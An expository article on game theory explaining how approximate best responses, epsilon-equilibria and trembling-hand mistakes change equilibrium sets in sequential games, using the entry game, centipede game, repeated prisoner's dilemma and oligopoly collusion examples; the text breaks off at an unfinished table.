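# Approximate best responses and mistakes in sequential games: how they change the set of equilibria, and what remains as they vanish

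## What does sequential rationality require, and how can it be loosened?

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions in which each person's result depends on what the others do. In a sequential game, players move in turn, and later players may have seen some of the earlier moves. The standard theory of these games assumes sequential rationality, which means that every player chooses optimally at every point where they might have to choose, including points that play never reaches if everyone follows the predicted course. This is a demanding assumption, because real players miscalculate, settle for good enough and make accidental moves. Game theorists have therefore worked out which patterns of play count as equilibria when players choose only nearly optimally, and which of these remain as the imperfection shrinks to nothing.

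### Game trees, strategies and Nash equilibrium

A game tree sets out the rules of a sequential game. It starts from a single point, branches at each decision into the available actions, and ends in final points that carry a payoff for every player. The sequence of actions leading to a point is its history. Players do not always know the history (a card player has not seen the other hands), so the basic unit of decision is the information set, which is the set of histories that the player who moves cannot tell apart. The same actions must be available at every history in the set. Hillas and Kohlberg (1996) note in *Foundations of Strategic Equilibrium* that the player could otherwise work out the history from the list of options.

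A strategy names an action at each of a player's information sets, even those that the player's own earlier choices rule out. Players can randomise in two ways. A mixed strategy is a single lottery over complete strategies, drawn before play starts, while a behaviour strategy has a separate lottery at each information set. Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that, for players who never forget what they knew or did, every mixed strategy has a behaviour strategy that gives the same probabilities over the game's end points, whatever the opponents do. So for players who optimise exactly, the choice between the two is mostly a matter of convenience. It matters more once players can make mistakes, because a slip in a single action is a different event from a slip in the choice of a whole plan.

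A profile lists one strategy for each player, and its outcome is the probability distribution over complete plays of the game that it produces. A best response is a strategy that maximises a player's expected payoff given what the others are doing. In a Nash equilibrium everyone plays a best response at once. Writing $u_i$ for player $i$'s expected payoff, $\sigma_i$ for that player's strategy and $\sigma_{-i}$ for everyone else's, the condition is

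$$u_i(\sigma_i,\sigma_{-i}) \ \ge\ u_i(\sigma_i',\sigma_{-i}) \quad \text{for every player } i \text{ and every alternative } \sigma_i'.$$

A simple example, the entry game, shows the problem with this condition in sequential games. A potential entrant chooses whether to enter a market. If it stays out, it gets 0 and the incumbent firm gets 2. If it enters, the incumbent either fights, which gives both firms −1, or accommodates, which gives both 1.

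"Enter, accommodate" and "out, fight" are both Nash equilibria. In the second, the entrant stays out because entering would yield −1 instead of 0. The incumbent then collects 2 whatever it had planned to do, so it has no reason to change its plan. Staying out is still a best response if the incumbent would fight only with some probability $q$, as long as $q$ is at least 1/2, because entering is then worth $(1-q)-q = 1-2q$, which is at most 0. There are therefore many equilibria in which the entrant stays out, and all of them depend on a threat that the incumbent never has to carry out and would not want to carry out if the entrant did enter.

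Hillas and Kohlberg credit Reinhard Selten with seeing, in 1965, that two players can each hold an unreasonable expectation that makes the other's behaviour look reasonable. His remedy was subgame perfection, which requires a strategy profile to be a Nash equilibrium in every subgame. A subgame is the part of a tree that follows some point, provided that it cuts through no information set and so can stand as a game by itself. In the entry game, the incumbent's decision is a subgame. Accommodating is the only optimal choice there, with a payoff of 1 against −1 for fighting, so "out, fight" is not subgame perfect.

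### Two more games

In the entry game, the questionable plan is a threat. It can also be a pessimistic expectation, as in a three-move game from Reny (1992), *Backward Induction, Normal Form Perfection and Explicable Equilibria*. Dilmé (2025), *Sequential Equilibria in Mixed Strategies*, uses this game as a running example. Player 1 either stops, which gives both players 2, or continues. Player 2 then either stops, which gives both 1, or continues. Finally, player 1 either stops, which gives both 0, or continues, which gives both 3.

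The two players' interests coincide perfectly here, yet stopping at once is a Nash outcome. If player 2 plans to stop, player 1 can have 2 now or 1 later and prefers 2. Player 2 never has to carry out the plan, so it doesn't reduce player 2's payoff. Backward induction, which starts from the last move, shows that this outcome is not subgame perfect. At the last move player 1 prefers 3 to 0 and continues. Player 2, expecting this, prefers 3 to 1 and continues. Player 1 then prefers 3 to 2 at the start. Stopping makes sense for player 2 only if player 2 expects player 1 to choose 0 over 3 at the final move. It is debatable whether that expectation is absurd, because player 2 gets to move only after player 1 has departed from the plan of stopping at once, and Reny's paper weakens sequential rationality for this reason.

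The centipede game, which Robert Rosenthal introduced in 1981, puts backward induction under much more strain. Two players alternately have the chance to take the larger share of a growing pile of money, and the game ends as soon as one of them takes. McKelvey and Palfrey (1992), in *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game*, had people play it in a laboratory. Engineering & Science's *Do Unto Others Before They Do Unto You* (1994) gives the stakes of their four-move version, in which one pot starts out four times as large as the other and each pass doubles both:

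| Course of play | First mover gets (dollars) | Second mover gets (dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| First mover takes at move 1 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Second mover takes at move 2 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| First mover takes at move 3 | 1.60 | 0.40 |
| Second mover takes at move 4 | 0.80 | 3.20 |
| Nobody takes | 6.40 | 1.60 |

At move 4 of the centipede game, the second mover gets $3.20 by taking and $1.60 by passing, so she should take. The first mover should therefore take at move 3, which means the second mover should take at move 2, and the first mover should take 40 cents at move 1. This prediction doesn't depend on subgame perfection, because the first mover takes immediately in every Nash equilibrium of the game, as Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018) point out in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*. Dropping the requirement that plans be credible allows a second outcome in the other two games but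 leaves the outcome here unchanged. A theory in which players pass has to relax optimality itself or change the payoffs.

### Beliefs where play does not go

Subgame perfection does not separately restrict a player's choice when the player cannot see which of several moves has occurred, because that choice does not start a subgame. Hillas and Kohlberg illustrate this with a game similar to the entry game. Player 1 can take a safe option worth 2 or choose one of two risky moves, M and B. Player 2 learns that player 1 took a risk but not which one, and picks L or R. R gives both players 0. L gives player 2 a payoff of 1, and gives player 1 a payoff of 5 after M and 4 after B. Player 2 should therefore pick L whichever risk player 1 took. But the only subgame is the whole game, so the equilibrium in which player 2 threatens R and player 1 plays safe is subgame perfect.

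What one wants to require is an optimal choice at every information set, and for that the player needs a view about where in the set play has arrived. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Sequential Equilibria*, made these views part of the equilibrium. Their object is a pair $(\beta,\mu)$, where $\beta$ is a profile of behaviour strategies and $\mu$ is a belief system: at each information set $I$ it gives every history $h$ in $I$ a probability $\mu(h)$, and these add up to one. Player $i$'s expected payoff from $I$ onwards is then

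$$u_i(\beta,\mu \mid I) \;=\; \sum_{h\in I}\mu(h)\sum_{z} P^{\beta}(z\mid h)\,u_i(z),$$

where $z$ runs over the final points that can follow $h$ and $P^\beta(z\mid h)$ is the probability of ending at $z$ if play continues from $h$ according to $\beta$. The pair is sequentially rational if, at every information set, the strategy of the player who moves there maximises this number.

Beliefs must also fit the strategies. Bayes' rule determines beliefs at information sets that play reaches with positive probability. At the others it would require dividing zero by zero, so Kreps and Wilson use a limit. A profile is fully mixed if every action has positive probability, so that play can reach every information set. Beliefs $\mu$ are consistent with $\beta$ if some sequence of fully mixed profiles converges to $\beta$ and the beliefs it generates by Bayes' rule converge to $\mu$. Suppose that player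 1 in the last example plays safe but slips into M with probability $\delta$ and into B with probability $3\delta$. Then player 2's belief in M is $\delta/(4\delta) = 1/4$ for every $\delta$, and therefore in the limit. If the probabilities of slipping into M and B were instead $\delta$ and $\delta^2$, the belief in M would be $1/(1+\delta)$, which tends to 1. So consistency can leave beliefs at a single information set largely free. It restricts beliefs more across several information sets, because the same sequence must generate all of them.

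A sequential equilibrium is a pair of strategies and beliefs that is both sequentially rational and consistent. Every sequential equilibrium is subgame perfect, and in every sequential equilibrium of the example above, player 1 chooses M. The definition already uses vanishing mistakes, but only to derive beliefs. Strategies must be optimal in the limit, but they need not be optimal while mistakes still have positive probability.

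It is easier to judge how much sequential rationality requires in a long game. Osborne and Rubinstein (2001), in *Extensive Games and Subgame Perfect Equilibrium*, discuss a chain store that faces a different potential entrant in each of $K$ cities in turn. The store gets 5 in a city without entry, 2 if it cooperates with an entrant and 0 if it fights. By backward induction from the last city, every entrant enters and the store always cooperates. This seems right with a few cities. With many, it means that an entrant who has just watched the store fight one entrant after another is still certain that the store will cooperate. Osborne and Rubinstein suggest interpreting the part of a player's strategy that play never reaches as the other players' beliefs about what that player would do. On that interpretation, the entrant's belief stays the same however often the store has fought.

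### Four ways to relax exact optimality

One way to loosen the requirement of exact best responses is to subtract a tolerance $\varepsilon > 0$ from the right-hand side of the Nash condition, so that no player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by deviating. This defines an ε-Nash equilibrium. The loss is measured before play begins, though in a sequential game it can also be measured later. Roy Radner, who used a tolerance of this kind to explain collusion between firms in long but finite rivalries, discounted later losses back to the start. *Contemporaneous Perfect Epsilon-Equilibria, Second Version* (2003) instead values them at the moment of the deviation, which is a stricter test.

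Another way to loosen sequential rationality is to assume that players intend to play best responses but sometimes make mistakes. Each action has a small minimum probability, its tremble, and a player gives an action more than that minimum only if it is a best response. *Trembling-Hand Perfection and Correlation in Sequential Games* (2020) describes Selten's perturbed games in these terms, and Selten's perfect equilibria are limits of the equilibria of such games as the trembles go to zero. Dilmé applies the minimum to complete strategies instead of single actions. The minimum can then naturally be read as a small chance that the player is irrational from the outset and follows some fixed plan throughout.

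Quantal response models make mistakes less likely the more they reduce a player's payoff, whereas trembles need not depend on the size of the loss. The models derive from psychology experiments in which people compared two lights or two sounds and answered more randomly as the difference became smaller. Goeree and colleagues replace the physical stimulus with expected payoffs: better actions get higher probability, every action gets some, and in a quantal response equilibrium (QRE) the players correctly anticipate each other's choice probabilities. In the common logit version, choice is uniformly random when the precision parameter λ is zero and approaches exact best response as λ goes to infinity. In the centipede game, passing at move 4 costs the second mover 1.60 dollars. Passing at move 1 costs the first mover 20 cents if the opponent takes at the next opportunity, and nothing if there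 is a fair chance that the opponent will pass. A uniform tremble makes the two mistakes equally likely, whereas quantal response makes the late one much rarer. McKelvey and Palfrey (1998), in *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games*, apply the rule separately at each information set and call the result a statistical version of sequential rationality.

The last approach keeps the players fully rational and puts the imprecision into the payoffs. In John Harsanyi's 1973 model, each player's payoffs receive a small random disturbance that only that player observes. Everyone still optimises exactly, but their choices look random to the other players and to outsiders. The disturbance can be small in the sense that it is always small, or in the sense that it is only rarely large. In the entry game, if the values of fighting and accommodating each change by less than 1, no incumbent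 ever wants to fight after entry, because accommodating is worth 2 more. If the disturbance is usually tiny but occasionally enormous, an incumbent will sometimes prefer a price war, and an entrant has to take that into account. Dilmé's version of Harsanyi's model is of this second kind, since for every strategy some possible disturbance makes it the player's best choice whatever the others do.

These approaches overlap. Goeree and colleagues note that some but not all quantal response equilibria are equilibria of a game with private payoff disturbances. *Contemporaneous Perfect Epsilon-Equilibria* shows that an exact subgame perfect equilibrium of a game with nearly the same payoffs is a contemporaneous perfect ε-equilibrium of the original game, and that the converse holds when nobody randomises. Kreps and Wilson found that sequential equilibria are exactly the limits of Nash equilibria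 of nearby games with both small mistakes and slightly altered payoffs. Dilmé starts from this result.

### A small loss is not a rare error

A tolerance limits how much payoff a player gives up, while a tremble limits how often a player goes wrong unintentionally. Neither limit implies the other, and the entry game has an example of each.

Suppose the incumbent intends to accommodate but fights by mistake 1 per cent of the time after entry. The error is rare, but the incumbent loses 2 whenever it happens, the largest loss that its decision allows. Now suppose instead that the incumbent would fight with probability 0.49. Entering then gives the entrant an expected payoff of $1 - 0.98 = 0.02$, so an entrant with a tolerance of 0.02 can stay out every time, making an error with probability one but losing only 0.02 by it.

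The trembling incumbent also loses 0.02 on average ($0.01 \times 2$), so a bound on the expected loss cannot distinguish a player who almost always chooses the best action from one who never does. The two measures also have different units. If payoffs are restated in cents instead of dollars, the loss of 0.02 becomes 2, but the probability of a mistake is still 1 per cent. The literature uses ε for both, which makes them easy to confuse. In an ε-Nash equilibrium, ε is an amount of payoff. In Roger Myerson's ε-perfect equilibrium, it is an upper limit on the probability of any action that is not a best response. In his ε-proper equilibrium, as Hillas and Kohlberg define it, a worse strategy has at most ε times the probability of a better one.

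### Limits of sets of equilibria

For each positive tolerance, the loss players are willing to accept, there is a set of approximate equilibria, usually a large one. A profile $\sigma$ belongs to the limit as the tolerance goes to zero if there are tolerances $\varepsilon_1, \varepsilon_2, \dots$ shrinking to zero, and for each $\varepsilon_n$ an equilibrium $\sigma_n$ at that tolerance, such that the profiles $\sigma_n$ converge to $\sigma$.

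In the entry game, let the entrant enter with probability $p$ and the incumbent fight with probability $q$. The incumbent's loss, judged before play, is $2pq$. With $\varepsilon = 0.02$, the ε-Nash equilibria form two separate regions. In the first, the entrant stays out at least about 98 per cent of the time and the incumbent would fight with probability of at least roughly 0.49. In the second, the entrant enters at least about 98 per cent of the time and the incumbent fights at most about 1 per cent of the time. As $\varepsilon$ falls to zero, the first region shrinks to the "out" equilibria with $q \ge 1/2$ and the second to "enter, accommodate". The limit is therefore the full set of exact Nash equilibria, including those that rest on the incumbent's incredible threat to fight.

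In every finite game, the limits of ε-equilibria as an ex ante tolerance vanishes are exactly the Nash equilibria, so this limit rules none of them out. Expected payoffs vary continuously with the strategies. If $\sigma_n$ converges, and no deviation from $\sigma_n$ gains more than $\varepsilon_n$, then no deviation from the limit gains more than zero as $\varepsilon_n \to 0$. Conversely, every Nash equilibrium is an ε-equilibrium at every tolerance.

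With trembles, however, an exact equilibrium of the original game need not be an equilibrium, or even be permitted, when the tremble is positive. Suppose every action in the entry game must have probability at least $\delta$, with $\delta$ below 1/2. Entry then happens sometimes, so fighting lowers the incumbent's expected payoff, and the incumbent fights only as often as it must. Entering is worth $1 - 2\delta$, so the entrant enters as often as possible. This is the only equilibrium of each perturbed game, and it converges to "enter, accommodate" as $\delta$ goes to 0. "Out, fight" is an equilibrium at $\delta = 0$ but is not in the limit. Dilmé calls profiles that fail a test of this sort fragile, meaning that no game sufficiently close to the original has an equilibrium near them.

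Selten's definition requires an equilibrium to be the limit of equilibria of games with trembles, for at least one sequence of trembles that shrinks to zero. Different sequences can favour different equilibria, because a sequence may make one mistake far more likely than another. If a definition includes both a tolerance and a tremble, it must also specify how fast one shrinks relative to the other for the limit to be well defined.

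## Should the loss be measured before play or when the choice arrives?

In Augustin Cournot's 1838 model of an industry with a few firms, each firm chooses how much to produce, and total output determines the price. In the Nash equilibrium, every firm earns less than it would if they all held output down, but if they did, each would gain by producing more. When the same firms compete year after year with no known end, the prospect of a price war can deter this. If the one-year game has a single equilibrium, a known end date removes the deterrent. No firm holds back in the last year and, by backward induction, none holds back in any earlier year, even if the industry will last for centuries.

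Radner's *Collusive behavior in noncooperative epsilon-equilibria of oligopolies with long but finite lives* (1980) showed that this conclusion depends on exact optimisation. Radner let firms settle for strategies that are close to a best response. If the industry's life is long compared with the number of firms, the cartel can then last for any given length of time in equilibrium. If the number of firms is large compared with the industry's life, all equilibria are close to perfect competition.

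### Why a long life protects a cartel

Radner's firms care about their average profit per year. A firm that breaks the agreement in the final year makes a one-off gain of $g$. If the industry lasts $T$ years, this raises the firm's average by $g/T$, which is within a tolerance of $\varepsilon$ once $T \ge g/\varepsilon$. Cheating earlier is less attractive, because the firm also loses the cartel profits of the remaining years. The same tolerance also sustains a cartel that the firms plan to end sooner, since cheating in its last year brings the same one-off gain.

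A simple market shows why the number of firms matters. Suppose that the price is 1 minus total output and that production costs nothing. A cartel of $n$ firms then produces 1/2 in total, and each firm earns $1/(4n)$. A firm that cheats for one year while the others keep to their quotas can earn $(n-1)^2/(16n^2)$ more. As a multiple of its own cartel profit, this gain is

$$\frac{(n-1)^2}{4n},$$

which is one eighth with two firms, about 2 with ten and 24.5 with a hundred. Suppose each firm tolerates an average loss of 1 per cent of its cartel profit. For the cartel to hold until the final year, the industry must last at least 13 years with two firms, 203 with ten and 2,451 with a hundred. The required life grows roughly in proportion to the number of firms, which fits Radner's comparison of the two.

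A firm in its final year arguably has no reason to average over years that have already passed. Radner also defined a version in which the firm averages over the remaining years only, as Mailath, Postlewaite and Samuelson (2002) note in *Contemporaneous Perfect Epsilon-Equilibria*. The gain from cheating at the end is then no longer negligible, but collusion can survive if it stops early enough. With a one-off gain of 1 and a tolerance of 0.01, the firms must have 100 years left in the last year of the cartel, counting that year, so they compete for the final 99. The cartel then covers 901 years out of 1,000, or 9,901 out of 10,000. Its share of the industry's life approaches one as that life gets longer, because the competitive phase stays the same length.

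### Two dates for the same loss

Mailath and colleagues replace averages with discounted sums. A payoff one period ahead is worth $\delta$ times as much as the same payoff now, where the discount factor $\delta$ lies between 0 and 1. Discounting has much the same effect as averaging over the whole game, because a gain in the distant future counts for little at the start. It also makes it easy to compare a loss measured before play with the same loss measured when the choice arrives.

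They consider games in which everyone sees all past moves, though players may move simultaneously within a period. Let $u_i(\sigma \mid h)$ be player $i$'s expected payoff from history $h$ onwards, valued at the date when play reaches $h$, and let $t(h)$ be the number of periods that have passed by then. With a common discount factor, a profile $\sigma$ is an ex ante perfect ε-equilibrium if

$$\delta^{t(h)}\big[u_i(\sigma_i',\sigma_{-i}\mid h)-u_i(\sigma\mid h)\big]\ \le\ \varepsilon \quad\text{for every player } i,\text{ history } h \text{ and alternative } \sigma_i'.$$

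It is a contemporaneous perfect ε-equilibrium if

$$u_i(\sigma_i',\sigma_{-i}\mid h)-u_i(\sigma\mid h)\ \le\ \varepsilon \quad\text{for every player } i,\text{ history } h \text{ and alternative } \sigma_i'.$$

The two definitions differ only in the factor $\delta^{t(h)}$, which is never greater than one, so every contemporaneous perfect ε-equilibrium is also an ex ante one. Without discounting, the definitions coincide, and when ε is zero both become subgame perfection.

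"Ex ante" can be misleading here, because it refers only to the date at which the player values the gain. Neither definition multiplies the gain by the probability that play reaches $h$, whereas an ε-Nash equilibrium does so implicitly. In the entry game, if the incumbent would fight with probability $q$, both definitions therefore require $2q \le \varepsilon$, even if the entrant always stays out. This rules out the incredible threat once $\varepsilon$ is small. The ex ante version still allows a real loss that happens late.

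### Cooperation until the last round

To compare the two measures, Mailath and colleagues reduce Radner's oligopoly to a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect, with these payoffs (the row player's first):

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3, whatever the other does. The players repeat the game $N+1$ times, in periods 0 to $N$. In every Nash equilibrium, both players end up defecting in every period.

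Now suppose that both players use trigger strategies, cooperating until someone defects and defecting in every period after that. A player who defects first before the last period gains 1 immediately but loses the 2 that cooperation would have brought in the next period, so defecting early lowers the player's total payoff if $\delta$ is above 1/2. Once someone has defected, neither player can gain by deviating from the strategy. The only profitable deviation is to defect in period $N$ if nobody has defected before. The gain is 1 when measured in period $N$ and $\delta^N$ when measured at the start of the game.

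The trigger strategies are therefore an ex ante perfect ε-equilibrium once $\delta^N$ is below $\varepsilon$. With $\delta = 0.95$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this holds for $N \geq 90$, since $0.95^{90}$ is about 0.0099. Two players who will accept a loss of one hundredth of a unit, valued at the start, can cooperate throughout a game of 91 rounds.

The contemporaneous test gives the opposite result. For any tolerance below 1, constant defection is the only contemporaneous perfect ε-equilibrium in which players use pure strategies, meaning that they don't randomise. This holds however long the game lasts. Cooperating in the last round lowers a player's payoff by 1, measured at that point, which exceeds the tolerance, so both players must defect there after every history. Their choices in the round before therefore can't affect the last round. Cooperating in that earlier round also loses 1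 and brings no later reward, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies back to period 0.

Mailath and colleagues' 2002 draft states this for all strategies, but a fairly large tolerance combined with randomisation is an exception. Suppose that $\varepsilon = 0.4$ and that each player cooperates with probability 0.4 in the last round if the record is clean, and otherwise defects. This lowers the player's expected payoff by 0.4, which is just acceptable. The other player's chance of receiving 3 adds 1.2 to their expected payoff in the last round, or 1.14 when discounted to the round before with $\delta = 0.95$. That is more than a player loses by cooperating in the earlier round, so the players can cooperate with certainty in every round except the last.

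*Approximate perfect equilibria in finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with asymmetric players* (Parilina, Pisareva and Zaccour, 2026) applies both definitions to milder punishments and to players who differ in patience and in how much they gain by defecting. After a first defection, both players defect for a limited number of rounds and then return to cooperation; a second defection ends cooperation for good. The punishment must last long enough to cancel the defector's gain, but end early enough that the betrayed player prefers returning to cooperation to defecting immediately. With the payoffs in the table and no discounting, one round of punishment is enough, provided that at least two rounds remain after it. If one player's payoff from defecting against a cooperator were 4.5 instead of 3, punishing that player would take two rounds.

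Milder punishment does not change the final round. Players who cooperate in that round give up the whole one-round gain from defecting, so a contemporaneous tolerance must be at least as large as that gain, however long the game is.

### Equilibria of games with slightly different payoffs

A tolerance can represent an economist's uncertainty about the payoffs as well as carelessness by the players. Suppose a model gives a lone decision maker 0 for action A and −0.01 for action B. If the true payoffs are −0.005 for both, choosing B is rational, but an exact analysis of the model would rule it out. An analysis with a tolerance of 0.01 would include it.

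Mailath and colleagues' theorem on games with nearly the same payoffs extends this idea to sequential games. Suppose a second game has the same rules, and every payoff, valued from any point onwards, is within $\varepsilon/2$ of the original. Then any subgame perfect equilibrium of the second game meets the contemporaneous definition in the original game. No deviation is profitable under the second game's payoffs. Switching to the original payoffs raises the value of deviating by at most $\varepsilon/2$ and lowers the value of following the strategy by at most $\varepsilon/2$, so a deviation gains at most $\varepsilon$.

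*Contemporaneous Perfect Epsilon-Equilibria, Second Version* also states the converse for pure strategies. We can prove it by building a nearby game in which the given profile is exactly subgame perfect. Working back from the latest decisions, we raise the reward for the prescribed action wherever it falls short of the best one, until a single deviation no longer improves the payoff. This raises the value of following the strategy to the value of the best response, which was at most $\varepsilon$ higher. Subtracting $\varepsilon/2$ throughout then leaves the value of following the strategy within $\varepsilon/2$ of its original value.

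The converse fails when players randomise, as Mailath and colleagues show with a game in which two players move once, simultaneously:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **B** | 1, 0 | 2, 1 |

B gives player 1 1 more than T, whatever player 2 does, and R gives player 2 1 more than L. Suppose player 2 chooses R, and player 1 chooses T with probability $\varepsilon$ and B otherwise. Player 1's expected loss is $\varepsilon$, so this is an ε-equilibrium. If each payoff changes by at most $\varepsilon/2$, B is still better than T by at least $1-\varepsilon$. So for any $\varepsilon$ below 1, player 1 must choose B with certainty in every equilibrium of the changed game. Player 1 rarely chooses T but loses 1 by doing so, which is too much for a small error in the payoffs to explain.

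The example also raises a practical difficulty, since a player 1 who decides by lottery has an obvious reason to ignore the result if it is T. *On refinements of subgame perfect ε-equilibrium* (Flesch and Predtetchinski, 2015) cites this reluctance as the motive for a "strong" version of approximate equilibrium, which excludes poor actions even when their probability is small.

The ex ante measure has no such connection with subgame perfect equilibria of nearby games. Cooperation becomes optimal in the last round of the prisoner's dilemma if the reward for mutual cooperation rises from 2 to 2.5 and the reward for defecting on a cooperator falls from 3 to 2.5. These changes are large for a player who is about to move. But in the 91-round game with $\delta = 0.95$, each is worth less than 0.005 when discounted to the start, so the original and altered games are almost the same under the ex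 ante measure.

### The horizon has to grow as the tolerance falls

Radner's result is compatible with approximate equilibria approaching exact ones as the tolerance vanishes, because that convergence holds the length of the game fixed. In every pure strategy profile of a finite game that isn't subgame perfect, some player has a profitable deviation after some history. Each such profile has a largest gain from deviating. Let $g$ be the smallest of these gains, which is positive because there are finitely many pure profiles and histories. A contemporaneous tolerance below $g$ rules out all of these profiles, as does an ex ante tolerance below $\delta^T g$ if the game lasts at most $T$ periods. Below both thresholds, the pure perfect ε-equilibria of either kind are exactly the pure subgame perfect equilibria.

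In the entry game, which has no discounting, $g$ is 1. For any tolerance below 1, "enter, accommodate" is the only pure perfect ε-equilibrium of either kind. If the tolerance is positive, randomised strategies close to this one also qualify, because the incumbent may fight with probability up to $\varepsilon/2$. They converge to "enter, accommodate" as the tolerance falls to zero.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the threshold for the ex ante measure itself shrinks as the game gets longer. For each tolerance, the table gives the shortest game in which trigger strategies sustain cooperation to the end, first with discounted payoffs and then with Radner's average over the whole game:

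| Tolerance | Rounds needed, discounted with δ = 0.95 | Rounds needed, average payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 136 | 1,000 |
| 0.0001 | 181 | 10,000 |

If the number of rounds stays at 91 and the tolerance falls to 0.001, cooperation in the last round fails the ex ante test too. If the tolerance then stays at 0.001 and the number of rounds increases, cooperation eventually passes. When both change at once, the result depends on their relative speed, and Mailath and colleagues point out that only defection remains if the tolerance approaches zero too quickly. Each tenfold cut in the tolerance requires about 45 more rounds with discounting, and ten times as many rounds with average payoffs. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium "for arbitrarily small ε" only along a sequence of ever longer games, not in any single finite game. The two measures can differ in a single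 game at every positive tolerance only if the horizon is infinite, as in Mailath and colleagues' example of a surplus that grows over time.

### Does a small loss overall excuse a large one later?

Benoît and Krishna (1996), in *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*, describe two ways a tolerance can understate a loss. A loss that is small on average can be large in total. For example, 0.01 per round comes to 100 over 10,000 rounds. If the tolerance limits the total instead, a loss that is small relative to the whole game may still be large relative to what remains near the end. With the trigger strategies in the prisoner's dilemma, the player gives up only 1 in total, but that means getting 2 instead of 3 in the last round.

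Discounting makes the problem worse in very long games. Flesch and Predtetchinski observe that, far enough into a discounted game, every strategy profile passes the ex ante test. In the prisoner's dilemma with $\delta = 0.95$, a player's payoff in one round can vary by at most 4, so changing strategy from some date onwards can gain at most $4/(1-0.95) = 80$, valued at that date. From period 176, a gain of 80 is worth less than 0.01 at the start of the game. A player could from then on cooperate for ever with someone who always defects, and the ex ante measure with a tolerance of 0.01 would accept it. Flesch and Predtetchinski conclude that the permitted mistake should be discounted along with the payoffs. They also suggest that tolerances might reasonably fall as play goes on because the remaining game is smaller and easier to understand.

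In the ex ante equilibrium, player 1 cooperates on the assumption that player 2 will follow the trigger strategy to the end. But player 2 will have a substantial reason to abandon it in the last round, and a player 1 who looks ahead should see this. Mailath and colleagues consider two ways to resolve this. Player 1 may not look ahead, which is odd for someone who can calculate the value of whole strategies. Or both players may commit irrevocably to their strategies at the start, but then nobody makes a fresh decision after any history, and it is hard to see why the definition should require near-optimality after every history.

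The argument for the ex ante measure is that overall payoff may be what matters. A firm that gives up some profit in its final year has still done almost as well over its life as it could have. Competition between firms, or imitation of successful ones, would put little pressure on it to change. Mailath and colleagues accept this point against their own definition, since they expect evolutionary selection to work on ex ante payoffs. It is also hard to explain under their definition why a player who can work out that a choice is within ε of the best doesn't make the best choice.

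The defence is convincing where something selects or fixes whole strategies. It is weaker for players who decide again in each round, because the loss that matters to them is the one they face at that moment. They would need some reason to cooperate in the last round other than the low value they put on it before play began.

Firms can still collude under the stricter measure, however. The prisoner's dilemma offers only full cooperation or defection, whereas a firm can reduce its output slightly. Benoît and Krishna present a theorem by Chou and Geanakoplos for games with continuous choices in which everyone could do better than in the one-round equilibrium. If the game is long and the players are patient, any positive limit on the total loss, however small, is enough to sustain cooperation.

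The market described earlier shows how this works with two firms and no discounting, so that the ex ante and contemporaneous measures agree. In the one-year equilibrium, each firm produces 1/3 and earns about 0.111. Let the tolerance be 0.0001, less than a tenth of 1 per cent of that profit. If both firms cut output by a small amount $x$, each gains about $x/3$, while cheating would bring a firm only $9x^2/4$ more. A small cut is therefore worth much more to the firms than the temptation it creates. In the last year, the tolerance permits a slight cut. The resulting extra profit is something to lose, so it supports a larger cut in the year before, and so on:

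| Year | Output of each firm | Profit of each firm |
|---|---|---|
| Last | 0.327 | 0.113 |
| Second to last | 0.303 | 0.119 |
| Third to last | 0.265 | 0.125 |
| All earlier years | 0.250 | 0.125 |

If either firm deviates, both return to the one-year equilibrium for good. The firms maintain the full cartel in every year except the last three. In the third-to-last year, profit before rounding is slightly below the full cartel profit of 0.125. Neither firm can ever gain more than 0.0001 by deviating, even when it measures the gain at the moment of choice.

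## Which equilibria survive when mistakes become rare?

The firms in the last example deliberately gave up a little profit because the loss was too small for them to mind. In the theory of trembles, players try to take every gain, however small, and miss one only by mistake. As mistakes become rarer, some Nash equilibria disappear. Which ones disappear depends on whose mistakes the players allow for and how likely each mistake is compared with the others.

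### Selten's perturbed games

In his 1975 paper *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*, Selten admitted that he had used the word "perfect" too early. He renamed his 1965 condition subgame perfection and kept "perfect" for a stricter one, which ensures that every information set is reached.

The mechanism, as van Damme (2002), in *Strategic Equilibrium*, sets it out, is a brief lapse of reason. At each information set $I$, the player who moves there has a lapse with a small probability $\eta_I$. Some unspecified psychological process then chooses the action, and it gives every available action $c$ a positive probability $\tau_I(c)$. If the player intends to choose $c$ with probability $\beta(c)$, the actual probability is

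$$(1-\eta_I)\,\beta(c)+\eta_I\,\tau_I(c).$$

Lapses at different information sets are independent, and their probability does not depend on what the player intended. A game with such lapses is a perturbed game. In an equilibrium of a perturbed game, each player's intention at each information set is a best response to what everyone will actually do, including lapses. A perfect equilibrium is a limit of these equilibria along some sequence of perturbed games in which every $\eta_I$ goes to zero. Selten proved that every finite game has a perfect equilibrium if players never forget what they knew or did.

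In the entry game, accidental entry gives the incumbent a reason to accommodate, which makes entering worthwhile. This holds whatever the relative sizes of the two players' trembles, so "out, fight" survives under no choice of small trembles. If accidental entry has a probability of one in a million, planning to fight lowers the incumbent's expected payoff by only about two millionths of a unit, but an exact optimiser avoids that loss just as it would avoid a loss of 2. The argument therefore relies on players who make mistakes but never ignore small differences in payoff.

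Perfect equilibria are also the limits of Myerson's $\varepsilon$-perfect profiles as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero. In an $\varepsilon$-perfect profile, every action has positive probability, and any action that is not a best response has probability at most $\varepsilon$. In the entry game with $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the incumbent therefore fights at most 1 per cent of the time and the entrant enters at least 99 per cent of the time.

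The term "ε-perfect" has different meanings in different papers. Some papers on stochastic games, in which the players' actions determine both their current payoffs and the situation they face next, use it for a limit on the payoff that a player can gain by deviating. That is much closer to the perfect ε-equilibria of Mailath and colleagues than to Myerson's condition, which limits the probability of a mistake but not how much payoff the mistake loses.

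### Are expensive mistakes rarer?

Because a single sequence of trembles is enough, a perfect equilibrium can depend on a strange view of which mistakes are likely, and Myerson (1978), in *Refinements of the Nash equilibrium concept*, proposed a stricter condition to exclude such cases. His example is a game in which two players move once, simultaneously:

| | L | C | R |
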